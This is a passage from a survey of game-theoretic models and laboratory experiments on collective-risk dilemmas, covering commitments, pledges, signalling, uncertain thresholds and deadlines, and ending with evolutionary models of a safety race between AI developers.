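In the main example, groups have five members, φ is 4 and the set-up cost is 0.25 units, below the maximum of 1.31 units under the first condition. The second condition requires compensation of only 0.15 units, about a seventh of a contribution. Compensation can be this low because a contributor gets back 0.8 of the 1 unit she contributes, so she saves only 0.2 by cheating, and because the proposers receive whatever the cheats pay. Once compensation is high enough, raising it further hardly increases cooperation.

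The third condition rules out lenient proposers. At φ = 4, proposers who go ahead with only one or two signatories can't compete with refusers if setting up the agreement costs anything. Those who insist on three, four or five meet the condition. The strictest requirement is always the safest by this test, yet proposers who insist on three are the most common in the example. A possible explanation is in the next table, which gives the average payoff of proposers minus that of refusers in a very large population containing only these two types.

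| Signatories required (F) | 10% propose | 50% propose | 90% propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 3 | +0.06 | +0.41 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +0.01 | +0.52 | +0.46 |
| 5 | 0.00 | +0.18 | +1.94 |

A low requirement helps proposers while they are rare because it lets them start some projects, but once they are common, a high one helps them because a player who refuses can then prevent the project she hoped to exploit. The best level balances these effects and rises when the project is less productive or the agreement costs more to arrange. It is four out of five at φ = 3 and the same set-up cost.

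A minimum participation requirement therefore creates a threshold in a game that had none. If an agreement needs four signatures and a player's three partners have signed, that player decides whether the project happens. Han and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol, which needed at least 55 ratifications, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which needed 11, as examples of treaties with such a minimum.

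Proposers still face a version of the free-rider problem that undermines institutions with fines. Contributors who sign but never propose avoid the set-up cost, so they slowly replace proposers. Defectors then replace the contributors, and proposers return. In the main example, proposers of all types together still predominate about two-thirds of the time. They do better than punishers because a proposer can gain more from an agreement than it costs to arrange. For example, a player who proposes one to four commitment free-riders spends 0.25 units and gains 3.

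Han and colleagues also consider agreements that last several rounds and ask whether proposers should carry on when some signatories cheat. At φ = 3, proposers can be lenient in agreements of fewer than ten rounds, but beyond about forty they should insist on as many contributors as they required at the start. The exact figures may be off because the printed payoffs for carrying on include compensation that, according to the text, the proposers give up.

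The most demanding assumption is that proposers can cancel the project for everyone. This isn't possible with a shared climate, where refusers would benefit from other countries' cuts regardless. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games?*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2015) compared leaving any group that contains a refuser with paying to limit refusers' share of the benefit. Restriction led to more contributions, especially in large groups, but it also requires a benefit that somebody can withhold. A simpler improvement is to let a third party arrange the agreement. In *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, Han, Pereira and colleagues found that this produced much more cooperation.

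### The same agreement in a collective-risk dilemma

The idea carries over to the collective-risk dilemma with a short calculation. Suppose that players may sign a binding agreement to contribute if at least M members sign, and otherwise keep their money. Arranging it costs nothing. Signatories now pay only in groups that succeed, so the difference in success between signatories and refusers becomes

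b(rΓ − cA)

where Γ is the pivotal probability as before and A is the probability that at least M − 1 of a player's partners sign. Without the agreement, A would be 1, because cooperators pay whatever happens.

When signatories are rare, A is almost equal to Γ, since a group with enough signatories nearly always has exactly the number required. The difference is then close to b(r − c)Γ, which is positive whenever the risk exceeds the cost, so the coordination barrier disappears in a very large population. With six players, a threshold of three and a cost of 10 per cent, the agreement barely changes the coexistence point at a risk of 0.5 (64 per cent of players sign, against 63 per cent who cooperate without it), but it lets a population reach that point from almost any starting state. At a risk of 0.2, where everyone would otherwise defect, 42 per cent sign and about half of all groups succeed.

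The agreement removes the risk of contributing in vain, but players are still tempted to let others sign. It also doesn't help players who imitate others when one group contains the whole population, because those who refuse to sign still end up with more than signatories in a group that reaches the threshold.

### Signals that begin without a meaning

Players might achieve something similar without a contract if they could see how many others are ready to act. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) asked how such signalling could arise among players who have not agreed what any signal means. Their game has a threshold but no risk of disaster. Sometimes there is a common good to produce; otherwise, contributing is pointless. Each player sees which situation holds and either sends a costly signal or stays silent.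 She then chooses whether to contribute based on whether most of her group signalled.

A strategy consists of four choices: whether to signal when there is a need, whether to signal when there is none, what to do if most members signal, and what to do if most are silent. Of the sixteen possible strategies, two coordinate a group perfectly if everybody follows the same one. In the first, players signal when there is a need and contribute when most signal. In the second, they signal when there is no need and contribute when most are silent.

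Copying can establish the first convention even among players who never signal or contribute. In one example, contributing costs 0.3 units, signalling costs 0.06, and a need arises 80 per cent of the time. A lone player who always contributes loses 0.3 units per game. A lone signaller loses only 0.048 on average, because she doesn't contribute when most of the group is silent. This loss is small enough that signallers can spread by chance, and once they are the majority in some groups, they contribute together and do well. The signal gains its meaning because the same players send it and respond to it. The second convention can't start this way, because its followers would contribute in response to defectors' silence.

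The cost of signalling influences which convention prevails. In this example, signalling under the first convention costs 0.048 units per game. Under the second it costs only 0.012, because players signal only in the rarer situation, so the second can replace the first. Players who also contribute when most are silent and withhold when most signal, but never signal themselves, can then replace the second, because they save the cost of signalling. Once nobody signals, however, these players contribute even when there is no need, so followers of the first convention can replace them. Signalling becomes common over a wide range of conditions as long as a signal costs less than about half as much as a contribution. If signals cost very little, both conventions can be stable.

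Pacheco and colleagues also find that signalling spreads more when the threshold is high, and that larger groups need a higher threshold for it to emerge. The payoffs help explain this. In their groups of nine, each unit contributed returns 1.11 units to the contributor once the group has reached its threshold, so a player who signals and then withholds her contribution is worse off for it. In groups of 18 it returns 0.56, so she gains from the deception unless the group needs her contribution to reach the threshold, which is more likely when the threshold is high. The main example therefore shows how signals solve a coordination problem, but it provides little evidence about players who have a reason to lie.

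### Free pledges in a ten-round experiment

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested free pledges in a game with both a threshold and a risk of loss. In Magdeburg, 240 students played in groups of six under the rules of the original ten-round experiment, with a 50 per cent risk. The computer made the choices in the first three rounds. It took €2 a round from every player in half of the groups, and €4 a round from only three players in each of the others, which left these "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Every group therefore had €36 of the €120 it needed when players began making their own choices for the last seven rounds.

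In half of the groups of each type, players simultaneously announced how much they intended to give, once after round 3 and again after round 7. Everyone then saw the individual pledges and whether the total would reach the target, and players faced no penalty for breaking a pledge.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal endowments | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal endowments | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

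Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of communication dramatic, but the evidence, though encouraging, is rather thin. Across all treatments, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges, compared with 7 of 20 without. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

Players largely kept their pledges. In groups with equal endowments, they pledged an average of €29.60 per group for the last three rounds and gave €30. In groups with unequal endowments, they pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80. Players whose contributions stayed close to their pledges were also more likely to be in successful groups. That doesn't show that keeping pledges caused the success, because a player who sees that her group is too far behind to reach the threshold has good reason to stop paying.

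With unequal endowments, the groups also had to agree on who should pay more. If everyone gave €2 in each free round, the rich would keep €26 and the poor €14, the same amount the poor could expect if they gave nothing and took the gamble. In successful groups the rich gave €3.17 on average in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in failed ones, and by the end both classes had given about €20 each. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. By contrast, *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that contributions from the poor differed much more between successful and failed groups. The poor gave 68 per cent of their money in successful groups and 40 per cent in failed ones, while the rich gave 49 and 41 per cent.

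### When a free pledge is credible

The usual objection to non-binding pledges is that a player who would gain by free-riding would also gain by promising to contribute and then not doing so, so the others should ignore her promise. Many experiments support this objection. According to *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation*, announcements of intended amounts were largely ineffective on average and worked only when players could also punish those who failed to cooperate. Letting players talk freely helps much more than having them announce amounts.

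The objection is weaker in a threshold game, because a player may want to keep her promise if she believes the others will keep theirs. Suppose each player in an equal group pledges €14 for the seven free rounds, which brings the total to exactly €120. If the others keep their pledges, she ends up with €20 by keeping hers, but can expect only €17 if she gives nothing, because the group then fails. The gap is wider by the second round of pledges, when she has €26 left and owes €6. Keeping her word still leaves her with €20, but breaking it leaves an expected €13. Her earlier payments are gone either way, which may be one reason players honoured the late pledges so closely.

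Such a pledge stops being self-enforcing if the group promises more than it needs, because someone can then give less without the group missing the threshold. Players are also less likely to keep it if they don't know where the threshold lies. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, the gap between pledges and contributions widened as that uncertainty grew. Non-binding agreements can fail to raise contributions even when the threshold is known. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, cite a study by Feige and colleagues in which groups that voted on non-binding contributions to a threshold public good gave no more than groups without a vote.

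The effect of a pledge also depends on who makes it. Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, varied whether one group member was trustworthy and whether the others knew it. They found that only trustworthy players could increase cooperation by pledging. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players persevere when their group was behind, but had no effect on committed free-riders.

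### Penalties that players can avoid

Del Ponte and colleagues tested pledges where the incentive to break them is strong. Their 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three, and each chose to produce from 0 to 40 units. Every unit earned money but raised the risk that a player would lose her income for that round. The risk was (total output/100)², so it rose gradually, with no threshold to aim for. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, while self-interested players would each produce 25.8.

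In some groups, players proposed limits for themselves, voted on the full set of limits and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. Other groups followed the same procedure, but members who exceeded their limit paid a penalty of 8 for each extra unit, which earned them 12 before the penalty. The results below exclude groups in which players also rated each other.

| | No agreement | Pledges | Pledges with penalties |
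|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Average pledged limit | – | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Players who joined | – | 85% | 80% |
| Pledges below the player's earlier output | – | 33% | 19% |
| Pledges kept | – | 90% | 98% |

Most players joined the agreement and kept their pledges, but output did not fall. The average pledge allowed more output than players produced without an agreement, so keeping it required no sacrifice. Penalties improved compliance, which was already high, but did not make the pledges more ambitious. Letting players rate each other did not reduce output either.

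The penalty was large enough to deter a member from breaking her pledge. If two members kept to 19.2 units, the third could raise her expected earnings from 154 to 194 by producing about 33.5, but if she had also pledged 19.2, the penalty would have been about 114. However, she could avoid the penalty by pledging more or by staying out, and the others would still be bound by their pledges.

This explains why penalties work in Han and colleagues' model but not in this experiment. In the model, every signatory owes the same full contribution, and a player who refuses to sign may stop the project from going ahead. In the experiment, players set their own obligations, and those who stayed out could still benefit from the restraint of those who joined. An earlier experiment by Cherry and McEvoy, which Del Ponte and colleagues also describe, comes closer to the model. Players paid a deposit they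 lost if they did not contribute, and contributions rose significantly when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined.

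## Uncertainty about the threshold and the deadline

A promise to contribute is most credible when everyone knows how much the group needs and by when. Scientists cannot tell climate negotiators exactly where a dangerous threshold lies, how much damage crossing it would do, or how much time is left. Experiments suggest that these kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation very differently.

### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

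In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips for a common project, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member suffered a loss, and each had a separate €20 to cover it.

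In the control groups, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In other groups, a computerised spinning wheel set a loss between €10 and €20, a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both, after everyone had bought their chips. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of her own, neither of which was binding. Ten groups played under each condition.

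| | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain why the uncertain loss did no harm. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. If the last player buys none, she saves €6 but receives €0.75 less from the project, so she is €5.25 better off before the loss. The smallest possible loss is €10, so she should buy 15 chips whatever the wheel shows, provided she expects the others to do the same. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

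With an uncertain threshold, the group can be sure of avoiding the loss only if everyone buys all 20 chips. Each player would then finish with €10, compared with a €4 deficit if nobody bought any. But one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. She also receives €0.05 from the project, but an expensive chip costs her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they all end up worse off by following their own interest than by cooperating. Cheap chips alone cannot prevent the loss, because they cannot take the group past 100.

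Players did better than this reasoning predicts, but not well enough to avoid the loss. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, 30 per cent of players bought nothing and 36 per cent bought exactly the ten cheap chips. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold had any chance of escaping the loss. That chance was at most 20 per cent, and none of the four escaped.

Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer. Two-thirds of these players said they had pledged mainly to encourage the others to contribute. They do not seem to have misunderstood the odds, since their average guess for the threshold was 151.

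### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The mechanism is easier to see in the basic model's group of six, where each player has 100 units, contributing costs 10 and the risk is one half. The table lists a player's average gain from contributing when the threshold is known to be three and when it could take any of several equally likely values.

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
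| Threshold is 3 | −10 | −10 | +40 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | −10 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +6.7 | −10 | −10 |
| Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If two others contribute, one more contribution is certain to be decisive when the threshold is known to be three, but has only a one-in-three chance of being decisive when the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four. With V equally likely values, contributing can benefit a player only if the expected gain, rb/V, exceeds the cost, cb. V must therefore be smaller than r/c, which is five here.

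Uncertainty below the limit can even increase contributions. When the threshold could be two, three or four, an outcome with four contributors is stable, because each would lose 6.7 units by withdrawing. The group then succeeds whatever the threshold turns out to be. Once uncertainty reaches the limit, nobody gains by contributing.

Uncertainty about the threshold matters less to players who imitate others in a large population, because they already don't know how many partners will contribute. If each group's threshold is two, three or four with equal probability, the critical risk rises from 0.29 to about 0.36. At a risk of 0.5, the share of groups that succeed at the coexistence point falls only from 86 to 81 per cent. Abou Chakra and Traulsen also found fewer successes with an uncertain threshold in their simulations of the ten-round game.

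Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, investigated how uncertain the threshold in the chip game can be before groups stop cooperating. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers its price of €1 only if W is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. They ran three new conditions with 300 more students and compared them with two from the earlier experiment.

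| Possible thresholds | 150 | 145–155 | 140–160 | 135–165 | 100–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an expensive chip to its buyer, within the range | – | €1.55 | €0.80 | €0.55 | €0.20 |
| Average contribution per player | 15.1 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Players who bought at least what they pledged | 98% | 80% | 55% | 46% | 18% |
| Groups certain to avoid the loss | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
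| Groups with some chance of avoiding it | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Success collapsed when the threshold range widened from 10 chips to 20. This is consistent with the predicted limit of 15.8 but does not locate it precisely. Contributions fell less abruptly than success did, by about a quarter.

Players in the 140–160 condition had little to gain by holding back. If the other nine players buy 16 chips each, a player who buys only the ten cheap chips can expect €13.20, compared with €12 for buying 16. Yet no group reached 140, and the highest total was 139. The group needs expensive chips from nearly everyone, so a few players who hold back can make everyone else's spending useless.

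The limit grows in proportion to the loss, so players can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the disaster is worse. With a range of 100 chips, for example, cooperation would be stable if the loss were at least €95 instead of €15. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster, however, makes little difference.

For climate policy, this means that better estimates of the threshold may not change behaviour until they are very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide for the point at which the polar ice sheets tip. Researchers hope to detect early warning signals of such tipping points, but these might narrow the range too little or come too late. In the chip game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but still no group avoided disaster. Even so, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning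 signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face none.

### When the odds are unknown too

The spinning wheel made every threshold in the range equally likely, and players knew it. Real thresholds are usually ambiguous, which in this literature means that the probabilities are unknown too. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared known with unknown probabilities using the original ten-round game, except that members of a group that missed its threshold always lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

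Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For another ten, a volunteer drew the threshold after the game from a bag of 52 balls, with four balls for each multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For a further ten, a participant in another room had decided how many balls each value would get, without knowing what the balls were for, so even the experimenters did not know the odds. Players could propose a non-binding group target before rounds 1 and 6.

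| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group contribution | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest | €120–126 | €58–122 | €26–118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that a group facing known odds does best by giving €100 in total and accepting a 54 per cent chance of failure, because giving more would leave too little money to protect. The average group gave almost exactly that, while players interested only in their own payoffs would have given at most €40 in total. The lower contributions under known odds are therefore not simply a failure to cooperate.

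Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is particularly harmful, but the evidence that it is worse than uncertainty with known odds is weak. In their regressions, contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Contributions varied more under ambiguity, but that difference was of borderline significance. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that results from other work also conflict on whether unknown odds are worse than known ones.

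Under both kinds of uncertainty, a group's first-round contributions predicted its later contributions well (correlations of 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds). Proposals were much less reliable predictors. Among the groups facing unknown odds, the one that gave least overall contributed €6 in the first round, and the one that gave most contributed €14. When asked about fairness, 40 per cent of players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of players who knew the threshold.

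Dannenberg and colleagues recommend early action as a credible sign of commitment. The players' explanations support this, but generous people give more in every round, so a group with several of them would show the same correlation even if nobody responded to anybody else. An experiment in which the researchers varied the first-round contributions would show whether players respond to them.

### An uncertain deadline

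Uncertainty about time has a different effect, because it gives players a reason to hurry. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, kept the target at 120 units and the risk at 90 per cent but varied what players knew about the last round. Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For 14 groups, the game could end after any round from the eighth onwards, with a probability of one in three each time, and for 15 groups, after any round from the sixth onwards, with a probability of one in five. The game lasted ten rounds on average in every condition, and all players knew this.

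A group whose members give 2 units each per round reaches the target in round 10. The game lasts that long only 44 per cent of the time under mild uncertainty and 41 per cent under strong uncertainty. To be certain of reaching the target in time, a group would have to give 15 of a possible 24 units per round under mild uncertainty and 20 under strong uncertainty.

Players gave more in the early rounds, and more so when the deadline was less certain. About two-thirds of the groups with a known deadline succeeded. Groups with mild uncertainty did about as well, while those with strong uncertainty succeeded less often. Early giving therefore made up for a slightly uncertain deadline but not for a very uncertain one, although the success rates are only rough estimates because there were so few groups.

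Successful groups also shared the burden less equally when the deadline was uncertain. Fewer players gave exactly their fair share of 20 units, and more players gave above or below that amount. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this polarisation and suggest that some players planned for a short game while others bet on a long one.

When the deadline was known, the contributions of players in successful groups hardly depended on what the others had just given. When it was uncertain, their contributions rose and fell with those of the others. Groups that failed showed this reciprocity less or not at all. Because players also respond to low contributions by giving less, reciprocity helps only a group that starts generously, which fits the importance of the first round in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment.

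Fernández Domingos and colleagues then simulated a population of 50 players who imitate one another and choose among five strategies. Three are to always give 0, always give 2 or always give 4 units. A "compensator" gives 4 when the others have given nothing, and a "reciprocal" player gives 4 as long as the others contribute. Always giving 2 is stable only when the deadline is known, as one would expect from the odds of reaching round 10. When the deadline is uncertain, the strategies replace one another in a cycle, and reciprocal players become the most common contributors.

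The simulation reproduces the polarisation, but not the lower success rate under strong uncertainty. It also assumes that payoffs influence copying very little. The intensity of selection is 0.16 when payoffs are measured in endowments, about a thirtieth of the value that Santos and Pacheco use.

### Waiting and stepping in

With a known deadline, waiting can be sensible. Suppose the six players in the basic example decide in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier players did. The first three can keep their money, because the group will then fail unless all of the last three contribute, and each of them will pay 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 50. The group always succeeds, and the last three players bear the whole cost.

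In the ten-round game nobody has to move last, but similar reasoning explains why players did better by holding back in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations. Players gave their fair share as late as the rules allowed, so the maximum payment per round determined when contributions began. A player who owes €20 can wait until round 6 if the maximum is €4 per round, but must start in round 1 if it is €2. Paying interest on the common account made players contribute earlier.

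Being able to contribute over several rounds also helps groups succeed. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, found that this matters most at intermediate risk, where groups succeeded more often and their members ended up better off. The benefit was greatest in large groups, where coordination is hardest. At low risk, defection is the only equilibrium whatever the timing, and high risk promotes sufficient contributions anyway.

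*Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) reports that, in a later model by Abou Chakra and colleagues (2018), a wait-and-see strategy works only if players know the critical time to contribute and their contributions reduce the risk effectively. The early payments in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the first condition.

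Hua and colleagues model players who defect at first and pay a fee to observe the game. These players contribute in the remaining rounds if the risk reaches or exceeds their tolerance limit and fewer than M members of the group have been contributing. Hua and colleagues call them conditional cooperators, a term that usually describes people who give when others give, as in the experiments with uncertain thresholds and deadlines. The players in this model instead contribute when others have given too little.

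In groups of six that need three contributors, with a risk of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.2, conditional cooperators who switch in the second round can coexist with ordinary cooperators and defectors. The longer they wait to switch, the fewer starting mixtures lead to this coexistence. If they wait until the fifth round, the expected length of the game, the coexistence disappears. As in the basic model, universal defection is stable in every case.

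Hua and colleagues also report that conditional cooperation makes cooperation possible at a risk of 0.25, below the usual critical value of 0.29. This result comes from the fee that conditional cooperators pay rather than from any willingness to cooperate. The tolerance in that example is 0.5, so they never switch to cooperating and are just defectors who pay 30 units over five rounds, with an endowment of 100 per round. The fee reduces what they save by not contributing from 10 to 4 units per round, which lowers the critical risk to about 0.12. Cooperators lose this advantage once the model includes ordinary defectors, who pay no fee.

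### Paying to learn the risk

In the model by Zhou and colleagues, adaptive players who pay to learn a randomly varying risk do best with a tolerance of about 0.5 because of the pivotal probability.

In a large population where ordinary cooperators and defectors earn the same, the average risk is 0.5 and contributing costs 10 units, the pivotal probability must be 0.2. Contributing then changes a player's expected payoff by 20r − 10 units, which is positive only when the risk, r, exceeds 0.5. A player who knows the risk can contribute only when it does, and gains 2.5 units on average. With a tolerance of 0.2 or 0.8, contributing only when the risk exceeds that level, she would gain only 1.6. The information is therefore worth buying only if the fee is below about a quarter of the cost of contributing.

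A much lower tolerance would be better for the group. If all players were adaptive with a tolerance of 0.5, every group would fail whenever the risk was below 0.5, and the average player would keep 82.5 units before the fee. With a tolerance of 0.1, she would keep 90.5, because contributing together benefits the group whenever the risk exceeds the 10 per cent that it costs.

In Zhou and colleagues' calculations, a higher fee makes adaptive players rarer. This reduces cooperation when the tolerance is below 0.5 but increases it when the tolerance is above 0.5, because adaptive players with a high tolerance mostly defect. More exploration helps groups succeed when the tolerance is low, but only up to a point when the tolerance is higher.

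Chance strongly influences all these results. Zhou and colleagues describe their intensity of selection, 0.5, as moderately strong, but at that value a player has only a 51 per cent chance of copying someone who earns a tenth of an endowment more. When all three types start in equal numbers, adaptive players take over the population less often, for most combinations of fee and tolerance, than the third of the time expected if payoffs had no influence.

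The model reproduces Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about the loss does not undermine cooperation, but only because copying depends on average payoffs when there are no adaptive players. A risk that varies around 0.5 then has the same effect as a constant risk of 0.5. The adaptive players are harder to compare with real people. Participants in the original experiment contributed more when the announced risk was higher, but they learned it for free. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, nobody could learn the loss before contributing, and knowing it would not have changed a player's best choice, because even the smallest loss justified buying 15 chips if the others did. Zhou and colleagues also keep the threshold fixed and known, so their model does not address threshold uncertainty, which caused cooperation to collapse in the laboratory.

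## Evolutionary models of a race between AI developers

In a collective-risk dilemma, free-riders gain only what they save by not contributing. An AI company that skips safety work saves the cost of that work and may also reach the market first and take most of the profit. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model of this situation, and later papers add punishments, rewards and voluntary agreements to it.

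### Speed, prize and risk

Two developers race for a prize B, which takes W rounds of safe work to reach. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures at a cost of 1 unit or skips them and advances s times as fast. Each round, the two also share a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that always skips safety procedures has a probability r of losing everything it has earned, while a safe one has no such risk.

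In the main example, B is 10,000 units, W is 100 and s is 1.5. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round if nobody monitors safety.

| Risk r | Both safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.6 | 122 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15 | 8 |

At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, but each earns more by skipping safety, whatever its rival does.

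Han and colleagues place 100 developers in a population, match them in pairs and let them copy one another by the Fermi rule. If the prize is large and near, the outcome depends on two conditions:

two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones: r > 1 − 1/s

copying favours safety: r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The second condition compares the payoffs of safe and unsafe developers when each is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It wins s times as fast, but keeps its winnings only if it avoids disaster.

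With s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers earn more if they are all unsafe, and copying leads them to be unsafe. Above 0.78, they earn more if they are all safe, and copying leads them to safety. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, because developers would earn more if they were all safe, but copying leads them to skip safety. If skipping safety tripled a developer's speed (s = 3), this zone would run from 0.67 to 0.89.

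The payoffs in the dilemma zone create two different problems, depending on the risk. In the main example, when the risk is below about 0.67, a developer does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer with a safe rival does best by staying safe too, so even an agreement without penalties could hold.

More developers make the dilemma worse, because a single unsafe developer takes the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers, the lower boundary stays at 0.33, but the upper boundary rises to 0.94.

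### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff, which comes almost entirely from market income. Conditional developers, who start safe and then copy their rival's previous move, become important in such a long race because they prevent unsafe rivals from gaining a lasting advantage. They make no difference in a short race, where a one-round lead is enough to win.

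When the prize is distant, copying in Han and colleagues' formulas favours conditional safety over always being unsafe once the risk exceeds 0.25. But developers would earn more if they were all unsafe whenever the risk is below 0.5, so Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement in this case.

This conclusion rests partly on a questionable payoff. A conditional developer with an unsafe rival skips safety in every round after the first, but the payoff formula gives it no risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, copying would favour it only when that risk was above 0.5, and the conflict would disappear.

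The conflict persists when somebody monitors the developers. Suppose a developer working unsafely has a 50% chance of being caught in each round and, if caught, loses that round's market income. Copying then favours safety at every level of risk, even though, when the risk is below a third, developers would earn more if they all worked unsafely.

### Why punishing every unsafe developer can do harm

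In the short race, at a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers each earn 62 units a round, while two safe ones each earn 51. Forcing the unsafe developers to be safe would therefore lower their payoffs. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The model's results depend heavily on measuring payoffs per round. Unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round to them. If only total earnings mattered, safe developers would earn more at any risk above 1 per cent, and over-regulation would hardly occur. Counting speed as a benefit makes sense if the winner can move on to another race or if society gains from having the technology sooner. But the model's "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to users or the public.

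In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, but this also slows the punisher. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 unit from an unsafe rival. The punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins. Copying then favours punishers even at low risk, where everyone would earn more by being unsafe.

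Unusually, punishment can promote safety even when it is inefficient. If punishment slows both the punisher and the unsafe developer by at least the unsafe developer's speed, the race stops and neither wins. Punishers still share the prize with each other, so copying favours them over unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. But safe developers that never punish can replace the punishers by chance, and unsafe developers then return.

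Rewards avoid over-regulation in this model. A rewarder gives up some of its own payoff to speed up safe partners, and safe developers that accept this help without returning it soon displace the rewarders. At low risk, unsafe developers then displace these safe developers, so the population ends up with the behaviour that earns it the most. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually work less well than punishment. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

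### Voluntary safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which only developers that break a safety agreement are punished. Two developers can sign the agreement before the race, and it takes effect only if both do.

| Strategy | Signs? | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
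| Punishing signatory | Yes | Safe, and slows down a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| Non-punishing signatory | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Safe |

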